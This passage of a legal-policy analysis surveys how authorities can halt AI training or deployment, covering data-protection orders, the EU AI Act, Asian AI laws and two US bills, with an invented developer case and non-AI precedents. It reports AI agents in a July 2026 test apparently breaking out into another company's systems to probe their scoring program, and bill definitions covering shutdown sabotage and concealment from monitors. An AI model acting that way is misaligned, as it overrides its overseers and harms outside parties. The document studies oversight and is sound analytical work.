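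X eventually named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid fines of 28.6 million reais, about $5 million. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after 39 days. The pressure on X came from losing one of its largest markets, which the court could impose without X's cooperation.

European courts had used intermediaries more gently. Perez discusses the 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, in which the EU's highest court required search engines to remove certain links from the results for a person's name. The claimant could rely on one order to Google instead of bringing a separate case against every publisher. But for each request, Google had to weigh privacy against the public's interest. A cloud company would have a harder judgment to make if it were ordered to stop "dangerous" training without being told which customer or run was meant.

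An order to intermediaries may also apply only within the country that issues it. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order that Google remove certain search results, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal of links under European privacy law. Brazil's block of X affected only people in Brazil. A similar order against an AI company would cut off local users but would not stop a training run abroad. To stop the run, an authority would have to reach the cloud company or the data centre's owner, and either might be in another country.

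### Data-protection orders against AI developers

The closest precedents for halting AI training come from data-protection authorities. They can forbid a company to use personal data, which may deny it training material. They also already have laws and staff. *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026) counts over 1,825 regulatory measures on privacy, data protection and cybersecurity in 133 jurisdictions, far more than in any other field in Sun's tracker. Regulators in other fields have sometimes found that AI companies fall outside their powers. When users of the Grok chatbot produced sexual deepfakes in January 2026, the British communications regulator, Ofcom, concluded that it had no jurisdiction over Grok's developer, xAI, because Grok is not a service on which users share content with one another.

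Brazil's data-protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train its AI models. Meta had just changed its privacy policy to allow this for public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The order was directly binding, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000 at the time) for each day of noncompliance. Meta could have paid that indefinitely, but the ANPD could also impose larger fines and suspend the company's handling of personal data for months. The ANPD would have needed the courts only to collect an unpaid fine.

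Meta complied and, in mid-July, also withdrew its generative AI features from Brazil, which the order did not require. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta agreed to notify users, make it easier for them to object and exclude the data of anyone under 18. The order delayed Meta's use of one source of training data by about two months. Meta could keep training its models on all its other data without shutting down any computers.

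Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, which had begun on 7 May 2024. The commission supervises X for the whole European Union because X has its European base in Dublin. In early August it applied to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it ask for an urgent order suspending or prohibiting the use of personal data. On 8 August X undertook to suspend its use of the posts it had collected up to 1 August. X made the undertaking permanent on 4 September, and the court struck out the case.

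The judge never had to decide whether the training was lawful, but X had given its undertaking to a court, which could have punished a breach as contempt. The application therefore worked within days, much faster than a full trial would have, but it came three months after the training on European posts had begun. It also did not stop xAI from releasing a test version of Grok-2 on 13 August, five days after the undertaking. In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into whether using Europeans' posts to train Grok had been lawful.

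Italy's order against ChatGPT affected deployment more than training. On 30 March 2023 the country's data-protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models and did not check users' ages. The Garante could punish disobedience with a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, giving users more information and letting them object to the use of their data for training. The models had finished training before the order, and OpenAI did not have to delete them.

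The ban had changed the service within a month, but the Garante took 21 months to fine OpenAI, imposing a €15 million penalty in December 2024. Sun lists this difference in speed between bans and fines as a general pattern. A court annulled the fine in March 2026, according to Sun on jurisdictional grounds and without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. If bans work because of the threat of a fine, a developer that expects courts to annul the fine has less reason to obey the next ban.

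These three authorities acted because of what the companies did with personal data. They had no power to stop a training run on the grounds that the resulting model might help someone break into computer networks, and they would have no authority over a developer that trained only on data free of personal information. They could also restrict a source of data without learning which chips were running or where.

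American regulators have gone further in one respect, by ordering companies to destroy models after training. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, gave it ninety days to delete any models or algorithms developed with its users' biometric data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid later agreed with the FTC to a court order that required it to delete algorithms derived from customers' images and barred it from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

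Perez notes that both orders relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted the material. A false statement would be perjury, but an outsider can hardly tell whether someone kept a copy of the weights, and further training can make a derived model difficult to recognise.

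## Powers to halt AI in current laws and bills

Few laws about AI let an authority stop anything. Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and developers' own safety policies, and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Only one of the seven, Article 93(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, applies to general-purpose models such as Fable 5, and none deals with training runs.

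### Seven laws out of forty

Perez identifies three kinds of stop provision: those that empower a public authority to order a halt, those that require a company to stop in certain circumstances, and those that require developers to build in a means of stopping. Without the first kind, no public authority can order a halt, and the company decides for itself when it must stop.

The AI Act contains all three. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar. Article 26(5) requires a firm using such a system to suspend it if the firm has reason to think that even correct use presents a risk. But only people the firm has assigned to oversee the system may press the button, and Perez found no authority that can order them to press it.

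| Law | Who can order a halt | What would stop | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission for general-purpose models, national authorities for AI systems | Availability on the EU market | Commission's enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026 |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Head of any central government agency | The running system | Enacted June 2020 |
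| Korea, Framework Act on AI | Minister of Science and ICT | A breach of safety duties, which may mean the service | In force 22 January 2026 |
| China, measures on generative AI | Several regulators | The service | In force 15 August 2023 |
| China, measures on human-like AI | Several regulators | The service | In force 15 July 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | State agencies | The system | In force 1 March 2026 |
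| California, AI Transparency Act | The developer, against a firm that licenses its system | That firm's use of the system | In force 2 August 2026 |

The count of seven in forty makes such provisions look slightly rarer than they are, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI. Texas, for example, must suspend or restrict the authorisation of an unsafe automated vehicle. But he includes some weak provisions. The Californian law cuts off only the offending customer, not other users. It requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. The customer must then stop using the system, and the state's Attorney General or a local government lawyer can sue if it doesn't.

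Most of the other instruments do not provide for a halt, and the rest are voluntary. Several large countries, including Australia, Britain, Canada and India, had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

### Korea, China and Vietnam

Korea's 2020 law comes closest to a general emergency stop. The head of a central government agency can ask a developer or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. As with a British prohibition notice, the agency doesn't have to find that the company broke a rule.

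But under the same law, the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company without one could cite its absence as good cause. Perez also doubts that a power spread so widely across the government could work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for using it.

Korea's newer AI law does little to solve this. It funds research into the shutdown function and lets the minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties. A company that disobeys faces an administrative fine. The minister must first investigate and find a breach, which makes the power slow to use in an emergency.

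In China, regulators usually suspend a service only after trying milder steps. Under the 2023 measures, they warn the provider, criticise it publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They order the service suspended if the provider refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious. For services from outside mainland China, the internet regulator notifies other bodies, which then take technical measures. Different bodies therefore order and enforce the halt, much as in Brazil, where a court had the telecoms regulator block X.

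The 2026 measures cover chatbots that imitate human companions. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Regulators can suspend the registration of new users and, if the provider refuses to make corrections, order it to stop the service. The maximum fine is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or twice that if someone's life or health suffers, so the order to stop matters far more. Perez observes that both sets of measures serve mainly to control information. They close a service to the public but leave the model behind it intact.

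Vietnam's law divides responsibilities more completely than any other national law Perez found. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and tell the authorities, who can also require a suspension. If the authorities find a risk of serious harm in a system that was already running when the law took effect, they can have it stopped before any incident. This wider power applies only during a transitional period, which ends in March 2027 for most systems and in September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance.

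### How the European Commission could withdraw a model

The Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Suppose Halden, the developer in the invented case, had finished its model and sold access to it in the EU, and the AI Office suspected the model could break into well-defended networks.

The Office would probably begin with an evaluation under Article 92, but it must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then examine whether the provider complies with the Act, or investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger large enough to affect the whole EU. According to ai-act-law.eu, a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt a systemic-risk investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article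 92* page.

Next, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with Halden. If Halden offers to reduce the risk, for instance by filtering hacking requests, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case. Halden's model would stay on the market during the talks, whereas Anthropic's models were offline during its talks in Washington.

If the talks fail, the Commission can "request" that Halden restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez treats such a request as binding because a provider that ignores it faces a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request for withdrawal doesn't require such an evaluation and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The talks are also optional, so the Commission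 could in theory request a withdrawal on the first day. If Halden sued, the Commission would still have to convince an EU court that so severe a measure was proportionate.

A recall can affect a model that customers already use. The Act defines recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use" of an AI system, but Article 93 uses the word for models, so Halden could dispute how much of that definition applies to them.

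ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* caps the fine at 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To impose it, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same cap applies to a provider that refuses access for an evaluation, so Halden would risk no larger a fine by obstructing the Commission at the first step than by ignoring a withdrawal request at the last. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

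If Halden doesn't pay, the Commission depends on national authorities. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision that requires a company to pay money is enforceable in every member state. Each government's designated authority attaches an enforcement order after checking only that the decision is genuine. The Commission can then use the country's ordinary debt-collection procedures, including seizure of assets. National courts can hear complaints about how enforcement is carried out, but only the EU's own courts can suspend it.

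This handover is well designed because the second body cannot reopen what the first has decided, but it applies only to money. A request to withdraw a model imposes no payment, so the Commission cannot use the same route to have national officials disconnect the servers. Article 93 also does not allow the Commission to give orders to Halden's cloud company. Perez found no instrument in force that covers the chips, the power supply or the servers on which a model runs. If Halden accepted the fine and kept its model online, the AI Act would give nobody the power to physically shut the model down.

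### Training before release

Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so it should learn of a powerful model before its release. But knowing about a training run doesn't give the Commission power to stop it. The European Commission says the rules on general-purpose models apply to companies that place them on the EU market, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability, so they don't apply to a model still in training.

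If a company keeps training a model that is already on sale, the Commission might be able to argue that a pause in training is one of the measures needed to reduce a systemic risk. The provider would reply that Article 93 does not mention training. The Commission's argument is even weaker for a separate, unreleased successor model.

Many leading developers have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice and promised to withhold or withdraw a model if they themselves judge its systemic risks unacceptable.

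Two legal changes in 2026 left these limits in place. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, did not alter Article 93, according to the Commission's consolidated text. The Commission also adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, whose preamble cites the Act's provisions on procedure for evaluations and fines. A request for withdrawal falls between the evaluation and the fine, and Article 93 sets no timetable for it.

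### What national authorities can do about AI systems

An AI system is a product built around a model, such as software that screens loan applications. National market surveillance authorities, which also check toys and machinery, supervise most of these systems. They have firmer powers to halt a system than the Commission has over models.

Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system both dangerous and in breach of the Act must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't act, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. If the measure is found to be justified, every other member state must act against the system too.

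Article 82 covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act. The authority must require the company to remove the danger, but other countries don't automatically have to do the same. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as missing technical documents. If the fault persists, the authority must restrict the system or have it taken off the market.

These authorities also have powers under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, 2019/1020, such as entering a company's premises. Each member state decides whether its authority uses these powers directly, through another public body or by applying to a court. The same AI system could therefore be subject to a directly binding order in one member state and a court-enforced order in another.

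Even here, the authority mainly controls whether the product may legally be on the market. It can reach a running system through a recall, but it cannot press the stop button that Article 14 requires. Responsibility can also move away from the company best able to stop the system. If a firm puts its own name on another company's high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the AI Act treats that firm as the new provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but it owes the new provider only cooperation and technical help, mainly for getting the product approved.

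The Omnibus affects high-risk systems more than general-purpose models. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, national authorities have fewer breaches to act on, and the law does not require a stop button.

### Two American bills

Congress has not enacted a power to halt AI systems, but two U.S. House bills from July 2026 would create one. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsors the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which addresses the most powerful models. Perez counts only the *AI Kill Switch Act* as a federal proposal for stopping AI, but the *FRONTIER Act* contains the broader halt power.

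| Measure | Who could order a halt | Who would enforce it | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary by fines, the Attorney General in court | Introduced 23 July, referred to a House subcommittee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Attorney General in court | Text dated 22 July, without a bill number |
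| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Nobody | In force since June 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody, though failure to report an incident carries a penalty | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody, though failure to report an incident carries a penalty | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The Secretary of Homeland Security would exercise nearly all the powers in the AI Kill Switch Act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the department. The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others online and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

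These companies' first duty would be to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring this. In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system or switching to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. CISA's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down would not be due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the rule's deadline.

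An order requires a "covered incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

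The company must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The order can be issued once the Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred. It must be proportionate, and it can require any of the actions that the company must be able to take.

The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it has carried out the order. Once it confirms, CISA must check compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or another forensic review. The EU's AI Act lacks this verification step. The weakness is that CISA's duty to check begins only when the company confirms. If the company never does, CISA has to use its general powers to investigate and demand documents.

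A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition doesn't suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill doesn't forbid the court to suspend the order during the review, so a company with a strong argument might get relief early.

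After a hearing, the Secretary can fine a company up to $20 million for each day it disobeys an order. The Secretary may also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can sue in federal district court to compel compliance. The bill contains no criminal penalty and does not require the Attorney General to sue. The Secretary would therefore depend on the Justice Department, as the FDA does, but only when the threat of fines had failed.

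Under one clause, which could undermine the rest, a technical defect that leads to a violation doesn't count as one if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause is probably meant to spare companies penalties for small mistakes, but it applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed could claim those 30 days while the model kept running.

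The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. Once the 60-day window for going to court has closed, a company would depend on the Secretary's goodwill to have the order lifted.

### What the Kill Switch Act would miss

The bill covers training runs only under a broad reading. The actions it lists concern inference, user access and the shutdown of a system that a company has already developed. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Secretary might order a company to stop further training of a deployed model that had caused an incident. The bill would rarely cover a new run, because no customer can use the model yet. California's S.B. 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered training and required some operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's run.

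The revenue test creates another gap. A model released in June earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" in the bill means that particular model, the law would not cover its developer until the following year at the earliest. The Secretary could correct this in the annual update to the definitions that the bill requires.

The bill would not have supported the June order against Anthropic either. The Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, and a jailbreak is only a reason to fear one. The test result that alarmed the inspectors in the Halden case would not have been enough for the same reason.

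It is harder to say whether the bill covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. By Perez's account, the OpenAI agents' main goal seemed to be understanding the program that scored their test. That looks like a system pursuing a goal its developer never intended. But the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a structured test of their hacking ability.

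Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs when they broke into another company's systems. This reading is more sensible. OpenAI would answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI might also be exempt if the models under test were not yet available to customers. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to events that remain inside the test environment.

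### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, which covers training and private use inside the company as well as public release. The Secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

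The order binds the developer as soon as the Secretary serves it. The first order would normally be provisional and could rest on a preliminary assessment. The developer can respond beforehand unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on new findings.

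The developer has protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The developer can apply for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. The developer could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, but suing would not suspend the order. A halt could therefore last 45 days, three-quarters of Halden's 60-day run, before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it. If the Secretary had acted on mistaken test results, the developer could until then seek a correction only at the department's own hearing.

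The Attorney General enforces the order, and can ask the same district court to enforce it and collect a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Once the Attorney General shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, the judge must issue an injunction. The judge cannot re-examine a final order in that proceeding, and the bar on early review seems to prevent re-examining a provisional one too. Except on constitutional grounds, a court could therefore have to enforce an order whose merits no court had examined. This removes the long wait for a judge in the Halden case, but also most of the protection that the wait provided. Wilful violators would face up to ten years in prison.

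Under the bill, an order also binds anyone who knows of it and takes part with the developer in the forbidden activity. Norvik, the cloud company that kept Halden's chips running after it received a copy of the inspectorate's order, would have risked the same daily penalty as Halden. The bill doesn't quite require Norvik to close the account, and Norvik could argue that renting out machines is not taking part in training. Still, its lawyers would find it much harder to advise waiting.

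Orders would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not evade a halt by slightly fine-tuning the weights and renaming the model.

Section 8 of the bill has no step for confirming that a halted run has stopped. The bill would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, with access to their systems and staff, and the Commerce Department could demand an extra assessment at any time. Those assessors could check a halt, but the bill doesn't give them that task. The AI Kill Switch Act handles verification better.

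The other gap concerns size. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If each of Halden's 16,000 chips performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the whole 60-day run would need

16,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

about a third of the threshold. Chips three times as fast would bring the finished model almost exactly to the limit. Even a larger run starts below it, and a developer could argue that an unfinished model is not a frontier model until it crosses the line. The bill does count a company that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model as a frontier developer, which suggests that the drafters meant to cover runs in progress. They could say so more clearly in the definition of the model itself.

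The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover Halden either. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the run's 23 million chip-hours would cost $69 million, well short of $100 million.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable. This looks like an attempt to prevent another order like the one in June, but it may not succeed, because an official could again cite export controls and national security without claiming that a catastrophe was imminent.

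### Executive Order 14409 and the state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 about a week before the June order against Anthropic. It requires officials to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The section on that arrangement states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Perez found nothing in the order that lets an official stop a training run or withdraw a model.

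The order divides security work among the Homeland Security and War departments, the Treasury and two White House offices without naming a lead agency. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution can punish someone after an attack but doesn't halt the model they used. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 adds no halt power either.

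California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents. Both laws count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

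Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to halt training or deployment. Perez found no such power in the AI laws of Colorado, Texas or Utah either, and he lists no frontier-AI law from Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own new duties on developers for incident reporting, risk disclosure and outside audits. But it would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal reporting rules.

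For now, a California developer whose model had deceived it would report the deception to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office might learn of the danger before any federal agency, but SB 53 does not let it order the developer to switch the model off.

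## Where divided authority breaks down, and the case for keeping it

An order that one body issues and another enforces can fail in five ways. The enforcing body may act too late, choose not to act, or lack the technical knowledge to tell whether the developer has obeyed. The order itself may be too vague to enforce, or a court may block it. Each of these has happened, mostly outside AI, and a single regulator would face some of them too.

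### Late and unwilling enforcers

A prosecutor or court usually learns of a danger only when the regulator sends its file. It has other cases, and it wants to be sure the order is sound before enforcing it, because it will have to answer for a wrongful raid or injunction. The delay is reasonable, but the regulator can't control how long it lasts. The American e-cigarette makers that ignored the FDA's warnings kept selling until the Justice Department sued.

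Congress shortened the wait in one field by requiring private companies to act before any public enforcer does. Perez explains that under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, a platform has 48 hours after a valid request from the person depicted to remove an intimate image published without consent. The victim needs no court order, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts only against platforms that break the rule. A cloud company could close an account just as quickly once a regulator had named it. But it could hardly decide in 48 hours whether a customer's model was dangerous, so a short deadline is better suited to carrying out a halt than to deciding whether to order one.

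An enforcing body may also hear a case and leave things as they are. For years, American courts have made bail and sentencing decisions using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented that its scores were inaccurate and racially skewed, and defendants challenged it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using it at sentencing, with cautions. The court had to decide only whether one man's sentence was lawful, and neither it nor any other body had the job of deciding whether the program should stay in use.

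Enforcers who take part voluntarily can leave. When the Conficker computer worm began to spread in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that register domain names worked together to contain it. According to a later review that Perez cites, one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because they would quit.

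### Telling whether the activity has stopped

The FTC's order against Everalbum specified exactly what the company had to destroy. Destroying only users' pictures would have left Everalbum with the face-recognition model, which was the reason for collecting them, so the order also covered the numerical descriptions of faces that Everalbum had made without consent and any model developed "in whole or in part" from the biometric data.

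But the FTC had only the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Perez thinks an agency that supervises a firm continuously might learn to check such statements, while a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access and expertise to do so. Nothing in his account suggests that Everalbum cheated, but the FTC would have had little chance of finding out if it had.

A lack of technical knowledge can do more harm when outsiders carry out the halt themselves. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. With the engine off, the air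 brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The train must have looked safely stopped to the firefighters. They needed someone who knew what was holding it in place. Regulators later wrote new rules on securing parked trains. Police shutting down a data centre would also need help from someone who knows the system. Perez points out that cutting the power can destroy logs that investigators need. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define the term.

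### Obeying an order in form only

In 2021 an American federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled in a suit brought by the games company Epic that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by preventing app developers from steering customers to other ways of paying. She ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made within seven days of a click, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple’s appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. Apple also restricted where the links could appear and put a warning screen in front of them, which the judge found was designed to deter users.

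Epic argued that the fee cancelled out the order. In April 2025 the judge agreed, held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on these purchases. She found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed the order and referred the matter to federal prosecutors for possible criminal proceedings (Courthouse News, *Supreme Court takes Apple contempt fight over App Store fees*, 2026). The ruling came nearly four years after the injunction, including the time taken by appeals.

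The injunction contained nothing about commissions. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, acknowledged this and narrowed the remedy, but upheld the contempt finding, reasoning that a party can be in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit". Apple (2026) argued in a Supreme Court brief that the injunction barred only specific conduct and that other appeals courts go by the text.

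The Supreme Court has not suspended the contempt order. Justice Elena Kagan refused Apple's request for a suspension in May 2026, less than an hour after the court distributed Epic's response (The Next Web, 2026). On 30 June the court agreed to hear the appeal, but only on the contempt question (MLex, *US Supreme Court to review Epic Games-Apple injunction compliance dispute*, 2026). In the term that began in October 2026, the justices will consider whether breaching an injunction's spirit is enough for contempt or whether the order must clearly forbid "the precise conduct at issue" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*).

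The answer matters for any halt that depends on an American court. Suppose a judge tells Halden, the developer in the invented case, to "stop the training run". Halden stops it, then starts a new job from the last checkpoint and calls it fine-tuning. Halden has a good defence if Apple wins. If Apple loses, the judge can punish Halden, but only after a hearing on what the order was meant to achieve, and the new job may keep running until then.

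### The Gulf of Mexico drilling moratorium

The Interior Department imposed its six-month halt on deepwater drilling in May 2010, at the President's direction, a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers. The department said that seven engineering experts had reviewed the policy, but five of them had never recommended a moratorium, Courthouse News reported.

Hornbeck Offshore, whose ships support deepwater exploration, sued. In June Judge Martin Feldman found that the department had not adequately explained or justified what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". He issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the department from enforcing it. Within weeks the department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with a longer explanation. Drilling companies complained that the two were nearly identical.

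In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt. He wrote that each step it had taken since the injunction "showcases its defiance", and he awarded Hornbeck $530,000 in fees and costs, according to Courthouse News. The regional appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reversed the contempt finding in November 2012 by two votes to one. It later replaced that opinion with a new one that reached the same result, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013).

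The majority accepted that the department had immediately tried to avoid the injunction's effect. But Feldman had forbidden enforcement of the first moratorium, and the second was a separate order. Judge Leslie Southwick wrote that if Feldman had wanted drilling to resume, that purpose "was not clearly set out in the injunction". In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, Judge Elrod (2012) dissented from the first version of the ruling because she thought the court should judge the department's conduct as a whole. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013), took the ruling as a sign of how hard it is for private companies to hold the government in contempt.

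The Fifth Circuit thus required the department to follow only the literal terms of an injunction, whereas the Ninth Circuit later required Apple to comply with an injunction's purpose as well. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, a regulator can reimpose a halt a few weeks after a court strikes it down. The FRONTIER Act would make this harder by banning a second provisional order based on the same facts.

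The dispute went badly for both sides. The department got its second halt, but only after a judge had found that it could not justify the first. Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, though the moratorium's effects are hard to separate from those of the spill.

### How often nobody stops an AI system

These cases show how a halt can fail, but not how often. Perez's incident study comes closest to a count for AI. It found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of cases. He used the AI Incident Database, in which a non-profit group has collected reports of harm and near-harm from deployed AI systems since 2020. Of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version, he set aside 80 for developing his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 without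 access to each other's answers.

The models first screened out 187 incidents in which AI was not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed the questions in advance. Where the models disagreed, he decided some cases himself and settled the rest by rules he had registered beforehand.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
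|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| An agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Courts, agencies and other public authorities made 99 of the 241 stops, successfully intervening in about 8 percent of all incidents. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a way to stop the system was feasible but didn't exist, which Perez attributes to missing legal authority in 506 cases and missing technology in 126.

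The figure of 506 depends partly on a rule Perez gave the models. He told them to count harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove the content. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Perez calculates that the legal share would fall from 80 to 68 percent if the 78 disagreements he settled with the rule counted as technical. This probably understates the rule's effect, because the calculation covers only those disagreements.

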